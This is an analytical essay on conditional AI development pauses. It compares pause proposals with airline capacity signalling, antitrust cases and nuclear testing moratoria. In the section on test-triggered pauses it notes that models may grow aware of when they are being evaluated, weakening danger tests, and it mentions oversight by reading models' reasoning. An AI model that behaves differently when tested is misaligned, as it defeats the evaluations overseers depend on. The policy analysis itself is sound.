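### What the slogan leaves open

"Stop if all stop" is clear about reciprocity, since nobody else has to stop if one rival carries on. But it doesn't specify what stops, what triggers the pause, how long it lasts, or who decides whether someone has broken it. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that laboratories would have to agree on most of these points first.

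Defining what would stop is difficult. Training larger models is the obvious candidate, and Emily Chang asked Hassabis about it at Davos, but companies also improve models after the main training run, for example by teaching them to reason at length before answering. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's own figures that almost all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from this later work. A ban on larger training runs in 2023 would not have prevented most of that progress. A ban on all improvement would draw a clearer line, but it would also cover bug fixes and safety training, and companies would soon ask for exceptions.

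A pause is less like "no gas," a ban on any use of poison gas in war, than the slogan suggests. It would be a limit of degree, because companies would keep running their existing models and training small ones, and someone would have to define where the frontier begins.

### The other limits on offer

Several people have proposed limits that specify some of these missing details. A limit is more likely to hold if everyone can tell what it forbids, outsiders can check compliance, and it doesn't burden one party much more than another.

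| Proposal | How sharp | How easy to check | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if all stop | Sharp on reciprocity, open on scope, trigger, length and judge | Hard, because companies can hide training runs | Followers, if each company freezes where it is; the leader, if others may catch up |
| Pause when a model fails a danger test | Clear steps, but no agreed danger level | An auditor can run the tests, if models don't see through them | Whoever builds a dangerous model, then anyone with a similar one |
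| Wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Sharp on time, vague on which models and uses | Needs someone inside the company | Companies that rely most on their own models |
| Limit how far models outrun people | No number, and meant to move | No common measure yet | The leader first |

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme in which a test result starts the pause. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. The developer or a shared auditor tells the other developers, who do the same. Everyone resumes only when the developers have analysed the danger and met a safety threshold.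 The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or the law, though an agreement between competitors could run into antitrust law.

This settles what stops and when, which the slogan does not. But Alaga and Schuett don't define the danger level or what makes two models "similar". They want a level high enough to trigger a pause only rarely, yet low enough to catch every model that could do severe harm, and they call the balance an open question. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which is easy to agree with when "sufficiently" is undefined. The scheme also gives a company a reason to test less thoroughly, since a failed test stops its own work first. Testing may also become less reliable. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated,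 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

Amodei's waiting period comes closest to a sharp number. Companies would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Anyone can count the days, but the rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, so a company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them qualified. There is also no single number to settle on, since Amodei gave a range and Anthropic itself waits 14 days.

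A wait of the same length would also set a company back more if its models already do much of its research than if its engineers do most of it. Foreign laboratories not covered by the law wouldn't have to wait at all, and if a developer had already released its model, they could use it for research while the developer could not.

The vaguest of the three proposals came from Altman and Brockman on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they asked for limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become, because people might lose control of a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*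 (2026). He asked how much smarter than people society would be comfortable with, rather than proposing human-level intelligence as the limit. That limit would also be unclear, because models are already better than most people at some tasks and worse at others.

### A number that could stand out

OpenAI has also suggested a measure. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or fragment of a text, with lower scores being better. Companies usually report its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Under his proposal, developers would not go below a first limit until they reached a milestone in monitoring,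 such as a replacement for today's practice of reading the reasoning that models write out.

Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be, but a score of 0.693, which is in the range he is worried about, could serve as a focal point. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that score means a perplexity of 2, where the model gives the correct next fragment a geometric average probability of one half. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 40%. People could remember and repeat a rule that nobody goes below a perplexity of 2.

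It would be a poor rule to enforce, though. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from text in its own internal codebase. The same model would score differently on another company's data, so laboratories would need a common test set that none of them had trained on. Reasoning at length also makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

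A common ceiling also stops the leader while everyone else catches up. That should appeal to Chinese laboratories and worry American officials. Publishing the scores may make the disagreement worse, because a company that knows how far behind it is can ask for more. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan (1982) found something like this when pairs of players divided 100 points, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning his own prize. Pairs tended to split the points equally unless the player with the smaller prize knew the size of both prizes. When he knew, they tended towards equal expected winnings, which gave him more of the points.

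Each company has also proposed something it already does. Anthropic had adopted a short waiting period, and OpenAI had its perplexity records ready. By the Vanguard's account, neither Pachocki nor the press coverage of his post mentioned another developer that had agreed to use the measure. That doesn't show bad faith, since people propose what they know, but even a small advantage to one side may prevent agreement, as when Crawford's students failed to coordinate over a ten-cent difference in payoffs.

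### A full pause or "pacing"

Since September the laboratories have used "pacing" as their common term. The chief executives who replied to Amodei accepted the term, OpenAI published its perplexity scores hoping to help "future pacing efforts", and Altman has said that pacing does not mean stopping. None of these chief executives has adopted "we stop if you all stop" as his own proposal.

Schelling's commanders both knew where the river was, but "pacing" does not yet give AI companies a limit that clear. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AI systems above a stated level of capability are developed in a given country or worldwide. Amodei uses it for a package of evaluators, testing, waiting periods and safety rules, while Altman uses it for progress that is slower than it could be. A company can call almost any speed pacing, so its rivals could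 never show that it had stopped pacing.

The companies agree on a little more than the word. Amodei's fifth principle for legislation would bar a company from training or deploying more capable models unless it met matching safety standards. Altman and Brockman's second principle was that progress past "successive capability thresholds" should require proof of sufficient safeguards. The two companies published these nearly identical rules on the same day, although Amodei wants a law and the OpenAI post described standards that developers work out together. If the laboratories are converging on anything, it is probably this rule, which also resembles the last step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

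The statements still include no thresholds. Lifland doubts that anyone can set them well yet, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature to avoid disputed judgements. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would be a plain number, but it would have to fall over time to have the same effect, because companies have been getting more out of the same computing power.

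Campaigners and some politicians still want a limit of "none". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote. This is simpler than any of the laboratories' proposals, but it would still need a test for whether humans can control an AI.

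In ordinary negotiations, the slogan probably won't lead the parties to a full pause, because they would have time to compare terms. The experiments with open bargaining suggest they would look first for a worthwhile and roughly equal deal, and the leading companies now say a threshold rule is a better deal than a full pause.

Years of marches and interviews about stopping together might matter most in an emergency. If an AI system caused a disaster and governments had a day to respond, nobody would have time to write a danger test or agree on a common set of data. Everyone could still tell their staff to stop training, and each would know that the others had thought of it too. OpenAI showed in September that a company can order a broad halt within days. Its rivals didn't join in, but the accident was OpenAI's and nobody had asked them to. If the parties did stop, they would have to decide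 how long the halt should last, and 60 to 90 days may be the only figure they had all heard before.

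## What happened when airlines and nuclear powers announced restraint

Other rivals have publicly offered restraint, and some left good records of what they did next. American airlines are the closest commercial case. For years their executives told investors that the industry needed "capacity discipline", which meant holding back flights and seats. Passengers who later sued said the airlines held back capacity even when demand was rising.

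The executives usually said it on earnings calls, where a listed company's managers discuss quarterly results with analysts and anyone can listen, including competitors. On a 2008 call, an Alaska Airlines executive said that high fuel prices required "a proportionate reduction in capacity across all carriers in any given market". Alaska would make some cuts and see what its competitors did, and it could reverse the cuts if it lost ground. That is close to "we will hold back if you do", except that Alaska was willing to cut first.

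### What the airlines did after the calls

Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, examined whether airlines cut seats after such remarks. They collected transcripts of 520 calls by 11 airlines between late 2002 and the end of 2016, and marked those in which executives used the phrase or, in the judgement of all three researchers, expressed the same idea. They marked about 41% of the calls by the older large carriers, such as American, Delta and United, and about 10% of those by low-cost airlines.

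They then matched the calls with monthly government figures for the seats each airline offered on each route between two airports. An airline holds one call a quarter but flies many routes. So in the same quarter, Delta might serve some routes on which every large rival had also talked of discipline and others on which one rival had not. Comparing those routes helps separate the effect of the talk from anything else Delta was doing at the time, such as saving fuel.

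When every large carrier on a route had talked about discipline, airlines on that route offered about 2% fewer seats over the next three months. The average change on comparable routes without such talk was 3.67%, so the cut was substantial by industry standards. Fares rose by roughly 0.6%, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

| Large carriers on the route that had talked of discipline | Seats an airline then offered there |
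|---|---|
| All of them (at least two) | 2.0% fewer |
| All but one | No clear change |
| This airline alone | 1.7% more |
| All this airline's large rivals, but not this airline | No clear change |
| The only airline on the route | No fewer |

The simplest innocent explanation is that executives were telling investors about cuts they had already decided to make. In that case seats should have fallen whether or not rivals joined in, and they did not. Another possibility is that executives were sharing news of weak demand, and that airlines cut back when they heard enough gloomy reports. But an airline that heard gloom from all its rivals and said nothing itself did not cut seats either. (This second test is weaker, since the silent airline may have had better news of its own.)

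Aryal and colleagues do not claim to have proved collusion. The airlines chose when to talk, and an unobserved factor may have prompted both the talk and the cuts. The effect also disappears when all the airports in a city are treated as one market, and it returns only when New York and Washington are left out. Still, unlike the students who played for £8 or $10, the airlines had a lot of money at stake, and their remarks committed them to nothing.

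The effect disappeared if even one carrier stayed silent, as the assurance game predicts when everyone needs everyone else to take part. The airlines were also taking a small risk. They could see a rival's schedule, though not the fares its passengers paid, and an airline that had trusted a rival too much could put its planes back within weeks. It would then face the same rival again the next quarter, on that route and others.

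Frontier AI laboratories, like the airlines, are few and follow one another's public remarks closely. Anthropic, now a listed company, also answers to analysts. But a laboratory that stopped training for three months while its rivals continued could not regain its position by resuming. It would also have more trouble finding out that they had continued, because nobody publishes a timetable of training runs. The airlines had an immediate reason to want restraint, since fewer seats meant higher fares. A laboratory would have to believe either that AI is dangerous or that a pause would save enough money to justify the lost progress, and antitrust authorities worry about the second motive.

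### Why a public offer can break the law

American antitrust law treats this kind of talk as a threat to competition even when nobody responds to it. The leading example is a case over newspaper coupons brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce that law, in its complaint *In the Matter of Valassis Communications, Inc* (2006). Two companies, Valassis and News America, published nearly all the coupon booklets in American Sunday papers.

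In 2001 Valassis raised its minimum price from $6 to $6.30 for a page in a thousand booklets, hoping News America would match it. News America did not, and took some of Valassis's customers. Valassis gave up after eight months, and by 2004 a price war had pushed the price below $5. On 22 July 2004 the chief executive, Alan Schultz, opened an earnings call by saying that Valassis would stop trying to win back its old half of the market. From 26 July it would quote News America's customers no less than the old $6, but it would defend its own customers at whatever price that took. He expected to see News America's intentions soon, and if it kept pursuing Valassis's customers, "we will go back to our previous strategy".

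Valassis settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and the order barred it from making such invitations again. Investigators had not found evidence to support a charge that News America accepted the invitation. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) gives three reasons for acting anyway. It is often hard to tell whether a rival has accepted an offer. Even an offer that nobody accepts can make coordination easier, because it discloses the speaker's "intentions or preferences". Punishing such offers also deters conduct that has no legitimate purpose.

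The middle reason is close to the supporters' case for conditional pause statements, which is that a rival who learns what you want finds it easier to act with you. The FTC went further and suggested that News America might have found the public call more credible than a private one, since securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts. The FTC's judgment that public talk between competitors was not harmless is weaker support than it may appear, because the FTC was acting against a risk and did not have to show that the talk had worked. It also stressed that the market had only two firms, where collusion was likely to succeed if they tried it.

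In 2010 the agency brought a similar case against the truck-rental company U-Haul. According to a law firm's note published by Mondaq (2010), U-Haul used an earnings call to tell its rival Budget that it would keep its own rates up as long as Budget's stayed within 3 to 5 per cent of them.

### Whether laboratories may agree to pause

A promise to stop if rivals stop has much the same form as Schultz's offer. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines what would happen if the labs acted on such a promise. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A coordinated pause is, on its face, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

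Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, safety might not count as one. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it contradicted the basic policy of antitrust law, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. A company would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and action by state attorneys general, who need not follow a lenient federal policy.

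The legal risk grows with the strength of the agreement. If each laboratory decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk, and a scheme in which each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor falls somewhere between. Felstead's main point is that commitment, notice to the others, verification and penalties would make a pause hold, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove that the companies had agreed.

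He writes about agreements, but the same law also gives companies a reason to keep their statements vague. Schultz got into trouble largely because he was so specific. The FTC remarked on the "extraordinary specificity" of his terms and said it did not want to discourage companies from discussing their strategy in general. A lawyer who has read the Valassis papers would probably tell a chief executive not to name rivals, dates or a trigger. "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" might satisfy that lawyer, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether lawyers influenced the wording.

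If they did, the statement's vagueness is weaker evidence of the insincerity that critics saw in it. But an innocent reason for the vagueness doesn't make the statement more useful to a rival. News America could have accepted Schultz's offer on the day he made it, because it knew which customers to leave alone and what to charge. Anthropic's June sentence was too vague for any laboratory to accept in that way.

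Anthropic has a better defence than Valassis had. The FTC said it would consider a speaker's intent, the likely effect and any business justification, and Anthropic, which has warned about AI for years, can point to a reason other than profit. It can also address its offer to the government instead of its rivals, as the employees did in July. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross stated thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would avoid the problem in the same way.

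### What the nuclear powers promised

Antitrust law doesn't bind governments in their dealings with one another, and the nuclear powers attached fairly exact conditions to their promises.

| Date | Speaker | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 1958 | Eisenhower | No American tests for a year from the start of talks, unless the Soviet Union tested | The Soviet Union tested after the talks began, but the United States held off |
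| 28 August 1959 | Soviet government | No tests unless the Western powers resumed theirs | The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, before the United States or Britain |
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy | No tests in the atmosphere so long as other states held none | Negotiators initialled a partial test ban 45 days later |
| 29 July 1985 | Gorbachev | No Soviet tests from 6 August to 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States stopped too | The United States kept testing, and Gorbachev extended the halt until February 1987 |

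### The halt of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union made the first offer in the spring of 1958, when it announced that it would stop nuclear testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) of 8 April, Eisenhower called this "peculiar" because the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually intense series of tests, the Americans were about to begin one, and the Soviet promise came with a reservation "in small type" in case the Americans went ahead. The Americans did go ahead, and the Soviet government later complained, in a document circulated by the United Nations, that it had stopped at the risk of putting itself at a disadvantage and that both Western powers had refused to follow its example.

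That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that an inspection system could police a ban. Their finding seems to have changed American policy more than the Soviet announcement did. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower called the finding "most important" because the Soviet experts shared it, and he offered to stop testing for a year while the governments negotiated. He would renew the halt each year after that if the inspection system was working and wider disarmament talks were making progress.

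The United States stopped on 31 October, in the middle of a series of tests. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few more days at another site. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise but that the country would keep to the halt "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped too. If Eisenhower had applied his condition strictly, the halt might have ended in its first week.

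None of the three powers tested again for almost three years, although they never agreed on inspection. When the Americans and the British extended their halt to the end of 1959, the Soviet government replied that only a Western test would free it from its pledge, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. Time magazine thought the United States now had to either suffer "the propaganda loss of starting first" or accept a halt without the safeguards it wanted. The embarrassment of going first was an audience cost, and for a while it restrained a government that doubted the bargain.

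Those doubts were reasonable. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records Secretary of State Christian Herter telling colleagues in December 1959 that experts had judged the system's ability to detect underground explosions largely from a single test. Eisenhower let the promise lapse that month. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he said that the United States considered itself free to test but would give notice first, and that it would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments in the meantime.

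On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it blamed Western threats over Berlin. Nobody had seen the preparations during the halt, although everyone could see the explosions that followed. According to a newspaper report archived by Papers Past, the British Foreign Office said that such tests take a long time to arrange, so the Russians must have been preparing while they were still negotiating. The American government later counted some 40 explosions within several weeks.

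An American intelligence estimate approved on 7 September, the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), attributed much of the Soviet decision to resume testing to growing technical needs, the most urgent being missile defence. By this account, the Soviet leaders kept their promise while they had little need for tests and dropped it when they needed them more, without having changed their minds about American intentions. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, but for four more days he left open an offer to end tests that produced fallout.

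A pause in AI training could go the same way. While large training runs were halted, researchers could improve their methods, prepare data and plan the next run, just as Eisenhower's laboratories kept working. A company that broke the pause would already have done months of preparation. Its rivals would also find a training run harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

The number of parties also caused trouble. Three governments took part in the halt, but France did not, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet pledge referred to "the Western Powers" resuming. It was unclear whether a French test counted, so a government looking for an excuse could read the phrase as it liked. Anthropic's condition, "developers at or near the frontier", could cause a similar argument over whether a Chinese laboratory six months behind counts.

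### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

The summer of 1963 is a very strong example for supporters of public statements. In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy (1963) said that the United States would not conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". By 25 July, negotiators in Moscow had initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space.

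But each leader knew before the speech on 10 June that the other was interested in ending nuclear tests. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy shortly before Christmas 1962 that the time had come to end them "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). Kennedy announced in the speech that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to hold the Moscow talks. He called his pledge "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help bring one about.

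They may have done. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech reports that Khrushchev praised it warmly to the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, the day after the two sides initialled the treaty. This may have been partly politeness, since both men had just got what they wanted. The speech also drew criticism at home. According to the think tank CFR, the *Columbus Dispatch* called it an "appeasement cue", and a Soviet reader could see that Kennedy had risked such attacks.

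The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a similar strategy a year earlier in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession in advance and invites the other to respond however it chooses. It then carries out the concession on schedule, even if the other side doesn't respond. The other side must be able to check that the step was taken, and the step must leave the first side able to defend itself. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first side pushes back only as far as it needs to and leaves the offer open.

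"We will stop if you stop" is a weak opening move by the rules of Osgood's GRIT, because it asks the rival to agree before either side has acted. Kennedy's pledge took effect at once, but he would keep it only while others held back. Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators, regardless of what other companies did, is closer to GRIT than its June sentence.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) that the events of 1963 had tested Osgood's idea and largely supported it. In his account, Khrushchev welcomed the speech within days and announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and each government dropped an objection at the United Nations that had annoyed the other. The two governments then agreed on a direct telegraph link between their capitals, the test ban and a sale of American wheat,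 before the thaw slowed in the autumn.

Etzioni acknowledged that the early moves required little sacrifice. The United States had held far more tests than the Soviet Union and had plenty of results left to analyse, and the Soviet bombers were probably due for replacement anyway. By Kydd's test, such steps show little about a government's intentions. There is also no way to know what would have happened without the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and by the end of 1962 Khrushchev was already asking for a ban. The speech probably made it easier for two leaders who wanted an agreement to reach one quickly, but it is much harder to argue that it made either of them want one.

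The treaty also worked because it left out underground tests. Kennedy had hoped to ban all tests, but the sides could not agree on how to inspect underground ones, so they banned only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance. Both sides kept testing underground for decades, and their weapons continued to improve. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years, which the signatories could tolerate because both countries were far behind.

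The nearest equivalent for AI would be a pledge limited to what outsiders can see, such as the release of new models. Trazzi once asked Hassabis for a promise of that kind. Rivals would notice if a company released a frontier model, so a pledge about releases would be as easy to check as a ban on atmospheric tests. But Amodei worries most about AI speeding up the building of its own successors. That danger arises inside companies before any release, so a ban on releases would not stop it, much as the ban on atmospheric tests did not stop countries from developing warheads through underground tests. And no frontier laboratory has the kind of lead over its rivals that the United States had over France.

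### Gorbachev's halt, which Washington did not join

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing in 1985 shows what can happen when a leader makes an offer and sticks to it but the other side doesn't want it. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reconstructs it from the archives. Gorbachev first proposed a joint halt in a private letter to Reagan in June. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own from 6 August, and he announced this publicly the next day. Over the following 19 months, the United States held more than 20 tests.

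Gorbachev kept strengthening the offer. That December, Time reported, he wrote that American inspectors could come to settle questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. In March 1986 he promised not to test until the United States did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The United States tested again, but he extended the halt in May. He extended it again that August and ended it only after an American test in February 1987.

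Reagan had several reasons to refuse, and few of them concerned what Gorbachev said. The Americans were in the middle of a weapons build-up that had begun in 1981, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Some American officials also believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusual number of tests just before its halt. Reagan told reporters that the Russians had "finished their tests", so a joint halt would prevent the Americans from catching up. Officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back Reagan's missile defence plan. Soviet papers prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit suggest that this suspicion was at least partly right, since they discussed how limits on testing could restrain American work on space weapons.

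American officials also remembered 1961, when the Soviet Union broke a moratorium on nuclear testing. Nearly a quarter of a century later, a White House statement of 19 December 1985 cited the 40 Soviet explosions as proof that "moratoria cannot be counted on" (Reagan Library, 1985). Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled that officials were determined "never to be taken in again". AI laboratories have only recently begun making similar promises, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one. If a company joined a pause and then quietly prepared to leave it, its rivals would probably remember that for as long as the companies existed.

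The way Gorbachev made the offer also counted against it. Reagan's staff received his letter only a day before the public heard the news, and many concluded that the offer was aimed at the public. Matlock called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". A year later FBIS (1986), the American government's monitor of foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev's latest extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in the West. The White House acted similarly. It hurried out its own proposal, for Soviet experts to visit the Nevada test site, to counter what one official called a "ploy", and Moscow dismissed the proposal as a distraction.

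So the statements did little to persuade the people who mattered in Washington. Later scholars think the halt itself did more. Alan Collins argues that Gorbachev's willingness to continue it without any response began to wear down Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found that it improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, allied governments and a few officials in the Reagan administration. The halt also put testing back on the agenda. Experts from the two sides met six times in 1986 and 1987 and measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment in 1988. In 1990 their governments ratified two treaties, pending since the 1970s, that limited the size of tests but did not end them.

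AI laboratories have less time than American and Soviet leaders, who could wait five years for that result. It is unreasonable to expect one laboratory to hold back alone for 19 months while its rivals release models.

The argument about timing applies almost unchanged to AI laboratories. A laboratory that has just finished a large training run gives up less by proposing a pause than one that is halfway through a run. Anthropic described its six-week delay in detail three weeks after releasing two new models. A rival could say about Anthropic's timing what Reagan said about Gorbachev's, but could not prove it any more than Reagan could.

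### When the other side did follow

Six years after Gorbachev began his halt, George H. W. Bush got the response that Gorbachev had wanted. On 27 September 1991, Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take many others off ships and off alert. He would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited it to take matching steps. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with a list that matched most of Bush's items and added some of his own.

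Even then, according to an adviser's diary that Bidgood and Revill cite, many senior Soviet officials doubted that Bush meant it, and Gorbachev's circle had to persuade them. But the two governments had signed a major arms treaty two months earlier, and the Soviet weapons programme had come to its natural end. The Soviet economy was also collapsing, and one official estimated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles. Bush had reason to hurry because a failed coup in August had made him worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Both leaders had come to see many of these weapons as a burden.

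Bush's offer suggests that restraint works best when the thing given up has lost much of its value to both sides. No chief executive sees his next model that way, and frontier models are gaining value. Bush's offer also differed from a conditional pause statement in the way that mattered most to a suspicious listener, since Soviet officials who thought it was a trick could watch the Americans carry it out.

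Bidgood and Revill draw practical advice from their cases, though they caution that three are too few to prove much. A government that wants the other side to reciprocate should act when both are at a similar stage in their weapons programmes. It should take steps that involve sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and explain exactly what they cover. It should also tell the other side privately before announcing the steps publicly, so that they don't look like propaganda.

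Amodei could follow most of this advice, but the last piece would put a company in legal danger. If he called Altman and Musk to discuss a slowdown before publishing an essay about it, they would find him more sincere, but the FTC would be more likely to suspect collusion. Officials in Washington and Beijing can speak privately without that risk.
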